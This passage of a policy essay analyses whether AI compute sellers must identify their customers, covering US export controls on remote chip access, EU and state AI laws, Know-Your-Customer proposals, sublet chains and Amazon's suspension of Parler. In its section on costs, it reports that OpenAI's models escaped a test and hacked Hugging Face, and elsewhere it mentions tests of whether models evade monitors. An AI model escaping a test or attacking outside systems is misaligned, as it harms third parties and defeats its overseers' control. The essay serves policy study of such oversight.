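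The other rules are conditions on licences to ship certain advanced chips to China, set out in a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). The rule requires the company that receives the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. It also requires the exporter to give the government a list of remote users that are based in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. These are customer checks on compute, but they apply only to chips shipped under such a licence.

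### California's vetoed cluster duties

The American bill that came closest to regulating compute sellers as such was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. Most of it concerned developers, but one section dealt with anyone who operated a computing cluster. The bill defined this as a set of closely connected machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second:

number of chips × operations per second of each chip ≥ 10²⁰

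If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as in the earlier example, the operator would need 100,000 chips to reach the threshold. Tarn's 8,000 chips reach 8% of it. SpaceX's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, would pass it.

The bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Whenever a customer used enough computing power to train one, an operator above the threshold would have had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to record the internet addresses the customer logged in from, keep its records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly.

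These duties would have fit Anthropic's leases far better than Quill's sublet. They would have required a few very large sellers to identify their very large tenants, most of whom they already knew. The bill would have done nothing about a scam run on a few hundred chips.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He said little about the cluster duties, but the veto blocked them along with the rest of the bill.

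### The EU AI Act and newer state laws

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without the cluster duties. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also concerns large developers. A 2025 Texas law forbids certain harmful uses of AI and applies to those who develop or deploy AI systems. None of the three imposes a duty on a company merely because it rents out chips, and no other state law of 2025 or 2026 seems to either. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 instead limits the state government's power to restrict the use of computing resources.

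The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties to companies that provide, import, distribute or deploy AI systems, and to companies that provide general-purpose models. Renting out machines is not one of these roles. A developer has extra duties if training its model took more than 10²⁵ operations, which the Act treats as a sign of systemic risk. The developer has to report this itself, and the compute seller has no duty to share the billing records that could confirm the figure.

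A compute seller can still come under the AI Act in two ways. If it offers a hosted model under its own name, it may count as that model's provider, though selling compute alone would not make it one. The Act also requires companies that supply "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. A cloud company might count as such a supplier, but its duty would be to help its customer comply with the Act, not to check what the customer is doing.

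The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, regulates cloud companies as such, requiring them to protect their systems from intruders and report serious breaches. These duties do not cover harm done by a paying customer.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

American export controls restrict where goods, software and technology may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing system for advanced chips. For years it treated renting out computing power as a service outside its regulations. It gave this advice about cloud computing in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

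Exporting a chip meant moving the chip itself across a border. A company that shipped one to Shanghai had exported it, but a company that kept it in Singapore and let an engineer in Shanghai log in had not, because only data crossed the border. BIS applied the same reasoning to software, which foreigners could use on an American server as long as they could not download it.

This distinction mattered little until October 2022, when BIS began to restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send such chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could therefore not receive the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from a Singaporean neocloud.

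The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the export of some trained models as well as chips. Under that rule, a cloud company could have aided a violation by letting a customer train such a model and then export it without a license. Sellers were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

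The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS published guidance the same day on training AI models for Chinese companies. Under that guidance, supplying chips to a cloud company could require a licence if the supplier knew that the company would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A rental could also require a licence if the chips were already abroad and their use changed to training such a model.

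The guidance therefore depended on the model's purpose. A Chinese company could still rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to train a chatbot. The seller would break no rule unless it knew the model had a forbidden purpose, and it could rarely learn that from its records.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced this test with a simpler one on 19 November 2026. The new test depends much more on how many chips a Chinese tenant uses than on what it does with them. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS decides each application on its merits.

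Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated for each chip and then added up:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It takes 750 H100s to reach the threshold, which is half of what Quill sublets to Fennel and less than 1% of the cluster that SB 1047 would have covered.

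An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's chips between two connected buildings, because sites that share work and copy data between them count as one data centre. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a little controlled American content does not apply either. The licence requirement also continues after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Norway starts with Norwegian tenants and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if somebody else imported the chips.

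Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 by a simple count. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it does not consider these systems the same threat to national security. ByteDance's video recommendation system, for example, could qualify, but a general chatbot from ByteDance would not.

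The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with an American parent are exempt if suppliers file reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

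The table shows how the rules for a large order of H100s have changed. It leaves out the rules on military and weapons uses, which can require a licence in any of these cases.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping the chips to China | Licence | Licence |
| Shipping them to a Chinese company's office in Singapore | Licence | Licence |
| Shipping them to a Norwegian neocloud that will rent them to a Chinese company | No licence | Licence |
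| Shipping them to a Singaporean neocloud with only local tenants | No licence | Licence |
| Renting chips in Texas to a Chinese company | No licence | Apparently still no licence |

The last row follows from how BIS wrote the rule. BIS attached a condition to the chips that applies when someone exports them or changes their use in a foreign country, but it did not define renting as exporting. Neither trigger applies to chips that have never left the United States. Wiley's lawyers likewise conclude that the rule narrows the old exception for cloud services without fully abolishing it. BIS also withdrew the control on trained models, so a Chinese tenant renting chips in Texas could probably take most models back to China.

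Under the rule, BIS expects overseas data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Its general definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and it can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids the facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by refusing to ask. This is the closest American law now comes to a customer-identification rule for compute, but it only requires a seller to find out whether a large customer is Chinese, not whether a customer is a fraudster.

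BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the details. Morrison Foerster expects arguments over the threshold and how to add up linked sites. The firm also calls some of what BIS wrote about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". Those companies and their compute providers relied on advice BIS gave in 2009 and 2014, so they would have a strong defence if BIS tried to punish them now.

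### Chinese tenants in overseas data centres

Several of those rentals have been made public. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, had installed more than 300 servers with Nvidia H100s in a data centre in Brisbane, Australia, and that within weeks a company in Beijing was using them. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the company was renting around 2,400 H100s, more than three times the new threshold.

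A year later the newspaper reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 servers with Nvidia chips, which the engineers' employer had rented there. Carrying the data by hand was faster than sending it over the internet and less likely to attract attention. The engineers planned to take the finished model back to China, so the chips never had to enter the country.

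In the case with the best-documented supply chain, Aivres, an American server maker, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had installed them in Jakarta for a customer it had already found, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech. INF Tech said it did no military research. The racks held 72 GPUs each, which gave INF Tech access to about 2,300 GPUs, equivalent to some 5,800 H100s.

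Nobody in this chain appears to have needed a licence for the rental. Nvidia's chips went to an Indonesian company in Indonesia, and INF Tech received only the use of them. Under the new rule, the same deal would need a licence because Indonesia is one of the five listed countries and because INF Tech's share is nearly eight times the threshold.

Large companies used the same route. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, had access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Japan through a Japanese neocloud, Datasection. Japan is not one of the five countries, so what the law demands there now depends entirely on whether the supplier or the data centre operator knows who the tenant is.

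These cases differ from smuggling, in which the chips themselves enter China. Secretly shipping chips to China was illegal even when a data centre elsewhere could legally use them for a Chinese tenant's work. From outside, it can be hard to tell which a data centre is doing. Stan mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has begun to require neoclouds outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits. Knowing a chip's location helps against smugglers, but it would not have exposed INF Tech, whose chips were where Indosat had said they would be.

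### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let the government control the rental itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate's banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senator Dave McCormick introduced a Senate version in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*.

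The House text of U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department may license. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The definition would cover chips in Texas, so it would close the gap in the table's last row.

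The bill would also lower the standard of fault. Its definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A seller could therefore break the rules by failing to make checks that a careful company would have made, even if it did not suspect its tenant. Criminal penalties would still require the proof of intent they require now. The bill would create no duty by itself, because the department would first have to write regulations and decide which uses are dangerous enough to cover.

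Something similar may soon become law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, backed a set of chip bills for the annual defence act on 3 December 2026. Faisal reports that the package includes McCormick-backed language on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Congress had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear whether the package would also cover chips in the United States or adopt the negligence standard.

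### One chain in three countries

Suppose Tarn is an American seller with machines in Texas, Quill is a reseller in Ireland, and Fennel is a tenant in Singapore. Quill sublets 1,500 H100s to Fennel, which uses them to run a hosted model. One of Fennel's customers has the model write thousands of false claims against Irish insurers.

Until someone complains, none of the three has a legal duty to look for the fraud. The EU's Digital Services Act applies according to where a service's customers are. Tarn is American, but its customer Quill is in Ireland, so if the insurers send Tarn convincing evidence of the fraud, Tarn has to act quickly or lose the Act's hosting exemption, if its service counts as hosting. Quill is Irish, but its customer Fennel is in Singapore, so the sublet probably falls outside the Act. Tarn may therefore face more pressure under European law than Quill, even though Quill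 chose Fennel as a tenant and Tarn has never dealt with Fennel. The insurers could still sue Quill or Fennel under ordinary national law. In an American court, they would have to show that Tarn did much more than keep the machines running.

No American or EU rule requires anyone in this chain to identify the fraudster. Tarn will probably only check Quill's name against the sanctions lists. The American proposal of 2024 would have required Tarn to ensure that Quill identified Fennel. It probably would not have required anyone to identify the fraudster, who rents no machines and only sends requests to Fennel's model.

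Now suppose Fennel's parent company is in Shenzhen, China. While the chips are in Texas, the November rule apparently doesn't apply. If Tarn moves them to a data centre in Canada, the rule does apply, because their total performance is about 24 million units, twice the threshold, and the sublet counts as indirect access. Tarn then needs a licence if it knows about the parent or deliberately avoids finding out. If Quill hides the parent and Tarn checks carefully but doesn't find out, Tarn has probably broken no rule. Quill's position is unclear, because BIS can hold an owner, an operator or another "party making the transfer" responsible, but Quill has never possessed the chips.

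| Situation | Who has a duty |
|---|---|
| Fennel's customer commits fraud and nobody has complained | No one has to look for it |
| Irish insurers send Tarn clear evidence | Tarn must act quickly to keep any EU exemption |
| An American publisher tells Tarn that Fennel trains on pirated books | Fennel must not infringe, but copyright law does not make Tarn cut it off |
| The fraudster's identity is unknown | No one has to establish it |
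| The chips are in Texas and Fennel's parent is Chinese | Apparently no one needs an export licence |
| The chips are in Canada and Tarn knows about the parent | Tarn needs a licence |
| The chips are in Canada and Quill has deceived Tarn | Possibly Quill, but the rule is unclear |
| Fennel rents 700 chips from each of two unconnected sellers in Canada and Norway | No one needs a licence if neither data centre has other such tenants |

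In the last case each seller provides about 11.2 million units, just under the threshold. Both can lawfully rent to Fennel even if they know its parent is Chinese. Fennel ends up with 1,400 chips, nearly as many as it got from Quill. Only Fennel knows the total, and it has no duty to tell either seller.

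## Whether compute sellers should police their customers

Existing law rarely requires a compute seller to find out who its customers are or what they do with its chips. Some researchers want sellers to check large customers on the government's behalf and turn away those that break the rules. Banks already do something similar to combat money laundering.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that sellers of AI computing power check their customers as banks do. They were responding to a gap in American export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. They opposed a complete ban on these rentals because they expected American cloud companies to lose business while Chinese developers found other suppliers. Rented chips are also easier to control than exported ones, because the seller knows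 how much each customer uses and can cut off access at any moment. Five months later, *Governing Through the Cloud* extended the proposal from identity checks to four roles for compute providers.

| Role | What the seller would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect buildings, machines and networks | Stop thieves from copying a tenant's model |
| Record-keeping | Keep customers' identities and chip-hours | Help investigators after an incident |
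| Verifying | Check identities and compare use with what the tenant declared | Notice that a tenant is training a model it did not report |
| Enforcing | Slow, limit or end access | Withhold chips until the developer has notified the government |

Heim and colleagues compare sellers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Sellers would hand over most of their records only when the law required it.

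### From sign-up to report

Suppose Fennel, the invented start-up, has grown and wants to train a frontier model. The seller first needs to know whether the order is large enough to matter. Proposals usually set the threshold in operations, which the seller can convert into chips:

number of chips = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds)

If an H100 achieves 34% of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Heim and colleagues assume, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 38,000 H100s for 90 days. (They give a figure of around 60,000, which implies a slower chip.)

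Fennel orders 40,000 chips. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the seller asks for proof of incorporation and the names of Fennel's directors. It also asks for the birth date, nationality and home address of everyone who owns at least a quarter of Fennel or has substantial control over it. It checks the answers against government registries and lists of restricted companies. Fennel has to say roughly what it wants the chips for, and the seller looks into anyone Fennel will sublet them to.

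Once the lease begins, the seller adds up Fennel's chip-hours, as it already does for billing. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off any that reach 100% without completing the checks. They expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

Heim and colleagues add a check on what the chips are doing. The seller compares Fennel's declaration with signs such as power use and traffic between machines. If Fennel said it would run a finished model but the signs point to training, the seller asks for an explanation. It can limit Fennel's access while it investigates, and report Fennel to the government if the explanation is inadequate.

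Compute sellers may ignore a duty to police their customers unless somebody enforces it. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, according to Egan and Heim.

### How much compute a frontier model needs

The argument for making compute sellers gatekeepers has four premises: frontier work takes a great deal of compute, sellers can detect large users, only a few sellers matter, and checks are less of a burden than the harm they prevent.

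On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Outsiders had assumed much more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

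The American executive order of 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to capture the next generation of models, including those that might be dangerous. Three years later, a developer can advance the frontier without reaching that threshold, which is a serious problem for any rule that applies only to models above it.

A compute threshold works better when it applies to a customer's total use than when it applies to each model. In December 2025 Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s. At 34% of peak speed, that fleet performs 10²⁶ operations in about three days. A seller that tracked each customer's total would therefore notice Anthropic within days, however little compute each model took. The total includes experiments and failed attempts, so it overstates the size of any one model. Egan and Heim estimate that it is two to four times the compute in the final training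 run. The overstatement matters little if the threshold only triggers an identity check.

A newcomer would be harder to notice. If better methods let it match today's best models with 10²⁵ operations, it would need about 3,800 H100s for 90 days, which many more sellers could provide. backslashN worries that proposals for international agreements assume governments can monitor every cluster large enough to be dangerous, which may soon be untrue. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's disclosure covers most of its models, and that the most capable may have taken more operations. Nesov guesses one of these took 3 × 10²⁶. If newer methods cut that by two-thirds, a developer would still need 10²⁶ operations to match it.

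Lowering the threshold would also bring in smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden small developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure four days later indicates that most of the year's Claude models are below ten times the proposed threshold and may not exceed it at all. This weakens Sacks's comparison but not his concern about small developers.

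Egan and Heim anticipated part of this. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly and lower it as training became more efficient. But efficiency can improve faster than a government can revise a rule, and people outside the laboratories may not know when it has. Only a voluntary disclosure by Anthropic corrected the public estimates.

Tests of what a finished model can do would be a better guide to its danger than the amount of compute used to make it. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to pace AI development using a score for a model's capabilities after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A compute seller cannot make any of these measurements without access to the model. Sellers are therefore badly placed to judge models, but they can help find the companies that others should examine.

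### Splitting work across sellers

Each seller can count only its own chips, so a customer can hide the size of an order by splitting it among several sellers, as criminals split bank transfers. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split them to avoid the report.

If Fennel split a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five sellers, each would see 20% of the threshold, too little to trigger even the 50% warning. Splitting the run would be difficult in practice, because Fennel would have to link rival companies' clusters, and SpaceX struggled to link even its own campuses.

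Using the sellers one after another would be easier for Fennel. It could train on 38,000 chips for 30 days, save the unfinished model, and move it to the next seller. It would complete the run in three months, and each seller would see only a third of the total but would also see Fennel using 38,000 chips at once. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate of use as well as the total. A rule that applied to any customer above either limit would catch Fennel.

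Running a finished model is much easier to split across sellers than training one. A company offering a dangerous model could rent a few hundred chips from each of many sellers without slowing the model down. Egan and Heim limited their proposal to development and left large-scale deployment for later work.

Sellers could find split orders by comparing customers, but antitrust law may restrict this, with good reason, because sellers could also use a list of who rents how much from whom to divide up the market. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would show two sellers which customers they share without revealing the others. A regulator that received each seller's totals could make the comparison without telling the sellers about shared customers.

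### Customers that move to laxer sellers

A customer that fails one seller's checks can try a seller in another country. When Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's services, the ministry's intelligence unit reportedly planned to move its data to another cloud. A developer with a dangerous project would have an even stronger reason to look for a seller that didn't check its customers.

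Egan and Heim recognise that American checks alone could drive customers abroad. They cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run in 2023. American technology companies owned most of them, so an American rule would have wide reach from the start. To extend that reach, Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that fail to meet them.

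The United States could also block chip sales to compute sellers that are lax about checking their customers. Under its export rule of November 2026, a data centre can already need a licence because it serves Chinese tenants. In principle, the government could require customer checks for every large shipment.

The threat is strongest against sellers that need new chips. A seller that already has 40,000 H100s can keep renting them out for years, and the government can punish only the violations it discovers. It has even less control over Chinese chips and smuggled ones. Still, a developer that has to use old or smuggled chips pays more and works more slowly, so checks can delay a dangerous project even when they don't prevent it.

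### Costs and prevented harm

Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect checks on compute to cost far less because few customers would exceed the threshold.

The number of chips gives an upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025. At 38,000 each, no more than about 420 customers could have been using enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a thorough check costs $100,000 a year, so the most that all the checks could cost is $42 million. The checks pay for themselves if

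reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the checks + cost of wrongful refusals

If we ignore wrongful refusals, checks that helped prevent a $100 billion disaster would need to reduce its yearly chance by only 0.042 percentage points, or about one in 2,400. A threshold of 10²⁵ raises the limits to about 4,200 customers and $420 million, and the checks would have to reduce the chance by ten times as much.

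Nobody knows whether checks would achieve even the smaller reduction. A seller's checks would miss models that need little compute, and Egan and Heim concede that some of these already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Customers who would pass any identity check can also cause harm. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A seller could perhaps have helped to shut the models down, but only after somebody noticed what they were doing.

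The case for basic checks on very large customers is strong mainly because the checks cost little. Record-keeping would help investigators even if it prevented no misuse. The case weakens as the checks extend to smaller customers, and weakens further if sellers have to judge their customers' purposes.

### When the gatekeeper is a competitor

Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the duties would cover only the largest sellers and customers. But those customers are the sellers' main rivals. Google would be checking Anthropic, and SpaceX would be checking a company whose models compete with Grok.

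A seller that had to classify a rival's work would learn more than the rival's orders already reveal, including when the rival started training its next model, how many chips the run used, and probably when it ended. Google DeepMind could use such information about Anthropic to time its own releases. Google's internal rules might keep the information from DeepMind, but Anthropic would struggle to tell whether Google's staff followed them.

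One solution is to have someone other than the seller check customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that a seller could ask a developer to prove it had notified the government before starting a large training run. The seller would need to see only that proof. A regulator or independent auditor could also examine a customer's owners, purpose and safety measures, then issue a certificate. Anthropic, for example, would show Google the certificate without disclosing its plans.

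Developers could also keep the detailed records themselves. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log its GPU-hours by type of work and let auditors check the log to verify that the company is shifting compute away from making models more capable. In their example, that work takes 66% of a company's compute without the shift and 20% with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a related plan to publish how the company divides its compute and to give outside evaluators access to its systems.

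A developer could leave work out of its own log, but sellers' bills would help an auditor find the gap:

unexplained use = GPU-hours on all sellers' bills − GPU-hours in the developer's log

Under this arrangement, a seller reveals only a total and learns nothing new about its rival. The comparison would not catch a developer that labelled a training run as customer service. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error in such audits to about 6%, but 6% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 is about 71,000 H100s, nearly enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days.

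### Amazon's removal of Parler

A seller can also misuse its position by refusing lawful customers. The best-known test came in January 2021, when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped serving Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives.

Over several weeks, AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that it said encouraged violence. After rioters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January, AWS concluded that Parler could not or would not remove such posts. On 9 January it told Parler it would suspend the account the next day. Google and Apple had already removed Parler from their app stores. Parler went offline because it had no other host ready.

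Parler sued on 11 January. It claimed that AWS owed it 30 days to fix any breach, and that AWS had conspired to protect Twitter, a larger customer and a rival of Parler. AWS answered that its contract let it immediately suspend a customer that broke its rules. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She found very little evidence of a conspiracy and thought Parler was unlikely to win its contract claim. The ruling was preliminary, and Parler later dropped the federal case. Parler's site returned in mid-February with another host.

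AWS had written rules, specific examples of violations and a record of complaints, much more than Musk offered when he claimed a right to take back Anthropic's machines. It also faced a plausible risk of further violence. But AWS decided by itself whether Parler had done enough, and its decision silenced many users who had not threatened anyone. The court considered whether the contract allowed the suspension, but did not have to decide whether a company should have such power over a lawful business.

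Parler was offline for about five weeks. A frontier developer might take much longer to recover, because few sellers have tens of thousands of connected chips available. A start-up that loses its chips during a training run may run out of money before it finds others. The power AWS used against Parler is therefore more dangerous when there are fewer alternative sellers.

A legal duty to police customers could make wrongful refusals more common. If the government fines sellers for serving a dangerous customer but not for turning away a harmless one, their safest course is to refuse anyone who looks unusual. Banks facing the same incentives have closed the accounts of whole groups of customers, a practice they call de-risking.

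A better rule would let a seller act at once in an emergency but limit what it can do alone. The rule might let the seller suspend only the machines involved, for a few days, and require it to give its reasons to the customer and an independent reviewer. The reviewer would then confirm the suspension or order the seller to restore the service. This would have given Parler a hearing on the facts and still let AWS respond to the risk of violence. The reviewer would sometimes be wrong or slow, but it would have no competing product to protect.

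### Duties designed for resale

Most proposals are designed for one seller and one customer. Egan and Heim ask sellers to look into subtenants, but that isn't enough for a chain of sublets. In the earlier example, Tarn Cloud rents chips to Quill, Quill sublets 1,500 to Fennel, and Fennel sublets 300 of those to Sedge, which runs telephone scams.

Suppose a second chain handles a hundred times as many chips, so that Sedge has 30,000 H100s and can perform 10²⁶ operations in just under four months. The table applies five possible duties to both chains.

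| Duty | 300 chips used for scam calls | 30,000 chips used to train a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that bind every later tenant | Tarn can cut Sedge off without waiting for Quill or Fennel | Tarn can also demand a declaration before training starts |
| Register of large leases | Probably too small to appear | Shows Sedge's lease and any others it has |
| Ban on anonymous subletting | Gives investigators a name, which may be false | Allows a thorough check of Sedge's owners |
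| Shared liability | Gives Fennel a reason to check Sedge | Damage may exceed what the companies can pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Compensates victims and can reward careful resellers | Insurers may refuse to cover the worst cases |

For its terms to apply to Sedge, Tarn has to require Quill to include them in its contract with Fennel, and to make Fennel include them in contracts with its own tenants. The terms should also give Tarn the right to enforce them directly against any later tenant. Otherwise Tarn has to threaten Quill, which then has to threaten Fennel, which may have gone out of business. But such terms only help after somebody has connected the scam to Sedge's machines, because Sedge will sign whatever terms Fennel gives it.

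A register would make that connection faster. An investigator who has to go through four companies, each with a 90% chance of having adequate records, reaches Sedge only 66% of the time. If the register holds every sublet, the investigator needs only one accurate entry, and the chance of reaching Sedge rises to 90%.

A register of every sublet would be expensive, though, and a register of large ones would leave out Sedge's 300 chips. A sensible compromise is to register leases above perhaps 1,000 H100-equivalents and require resellers to keep their own records of smaller ones. This would miss a company that rented 300 chips from each of ten resellers, unless the resellers also reported who their customers were and how many chips each rented. The register should be confidential, because publishing it would show every seller its rivals' customers, but the operator could publish totals. Those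 totals would also help competition authorities, which have no reliable figures on who controls or uses AI chips.

A ban on anonymous subletting would require Fennel to verify Sedge's identity before handing over the chips. Quill and Fennel could still keep the names from Tarn by giving them to an independent party. The check has to suit the size of the lease, because a company that rents eight chips for an afternoon will not wait a week while somebody investigates its owners. Even a thorough check can fail. If five people each own 20% of a company, they all fall below the usual 25% ownership threshold, and investigators would have to find out which of them controlled it.

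Fennel may not bother with any of this unless it stands to lose money. Say a check costs $5,000 and catches half of all scammers, 2% of tenants like Sedge are scammers, and each one costs its victims $2 million. Checking one tenant then prevents an average loss of

2% × 50% × $2 million = $20,000

Fennel pays for the check, but the benefit goes to the rest of society. If Fennel is liable for the victims' losses, spending $5,000 on the check saves it an expected $20,000, so it has good reason to check. But if Fennel has only $400,000, it cannot lose more than that. Its expected saving falls to $4,000, which is less than the check costs, so it would rather take the risk.

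Making Tarn and Quill also liable for the whole loss would protect the victims, since at least one of the three companies could probably pay. But Tarn would probably respond by forbidding sublets, which would leave its tenants with idle chips and small developers with fewer sellers. A fairer rule would make each company liable for what it could have prevented. Fennel would owe the most because it rented to Sedge without checking.

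Compulsory insurance could then cover what Fennel cannot pay. An insurer that expects an average loss of $40,000 on an unchecked tenant and $20,000 on a checked one can offer a discount of up to $20,000 for the check. If the premium is the same either way, Fennel again loses its incentive to check. Insurers can price telephone fraud because they can collect data on it. They have no comparable data on disasters caused by frontier models, so they would probably exclude those or demand premiums that only the largest companies could pay.

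For small sublets, identity checks combined with liability and insurance look most useful. For very large ones, a register matters more, because compensation paid afterwards would do little to repair a disaster. Terms that bind later tenants add little burden and belong in both small and large sublets.

### Does concentration help oversight?

Some of the case for gatekeepers depends on the market having few sellers. Heim and colleagues argue that compute is a good point at which to regulate AI partly because its supply chain is concentrated, and they note that far fewer companies can host frontier models than can run a bank. If they are right, bringing in more sellers might make AI harder to oversee.

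Supervising only the five largest owners of AI compute would leave plenty of room for a dangerous project. Those five held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and everyone else held the equivalent of 5.8 million H100s. If those remaining chips were in large enough clusters, they could support about 150 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

A government would instead have to supervise every seller with enough connected chips for such a run. There cannot be many of these sellers, however competitive the market is. Even if owners divided the world's 20 million H100-equivalents into equal fleets of 38,000, there would be only about 530 fleets. Oversight is manageable because training runs need so many chips, whether or not a handful of companies own most of them.

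Concentration matters more at lower thresholds. For runs of 10²⁵ operations, the same calculation allows about 5,300 owners, and a regulator would struggle to inspect them all. If frontier training keeps getting cheaper, threshold-based checks will become less reliable and the case for concentration will become stronger.

Having few sellers also creates problems for the regulator. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX develop their own models, so they would be checking their own laboratories. Heim and colleagues want the duties to also cover a company's internal use, but a seller has less reason to report its own laboratory than to report an outside customer. Egan and Heim warn that sellers know far more about the technology than a new regulator would, and that the regulator could end up serving the industry's interests. The regulator would also hesitate to suspend a seller on which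 thousands of businesses depend.

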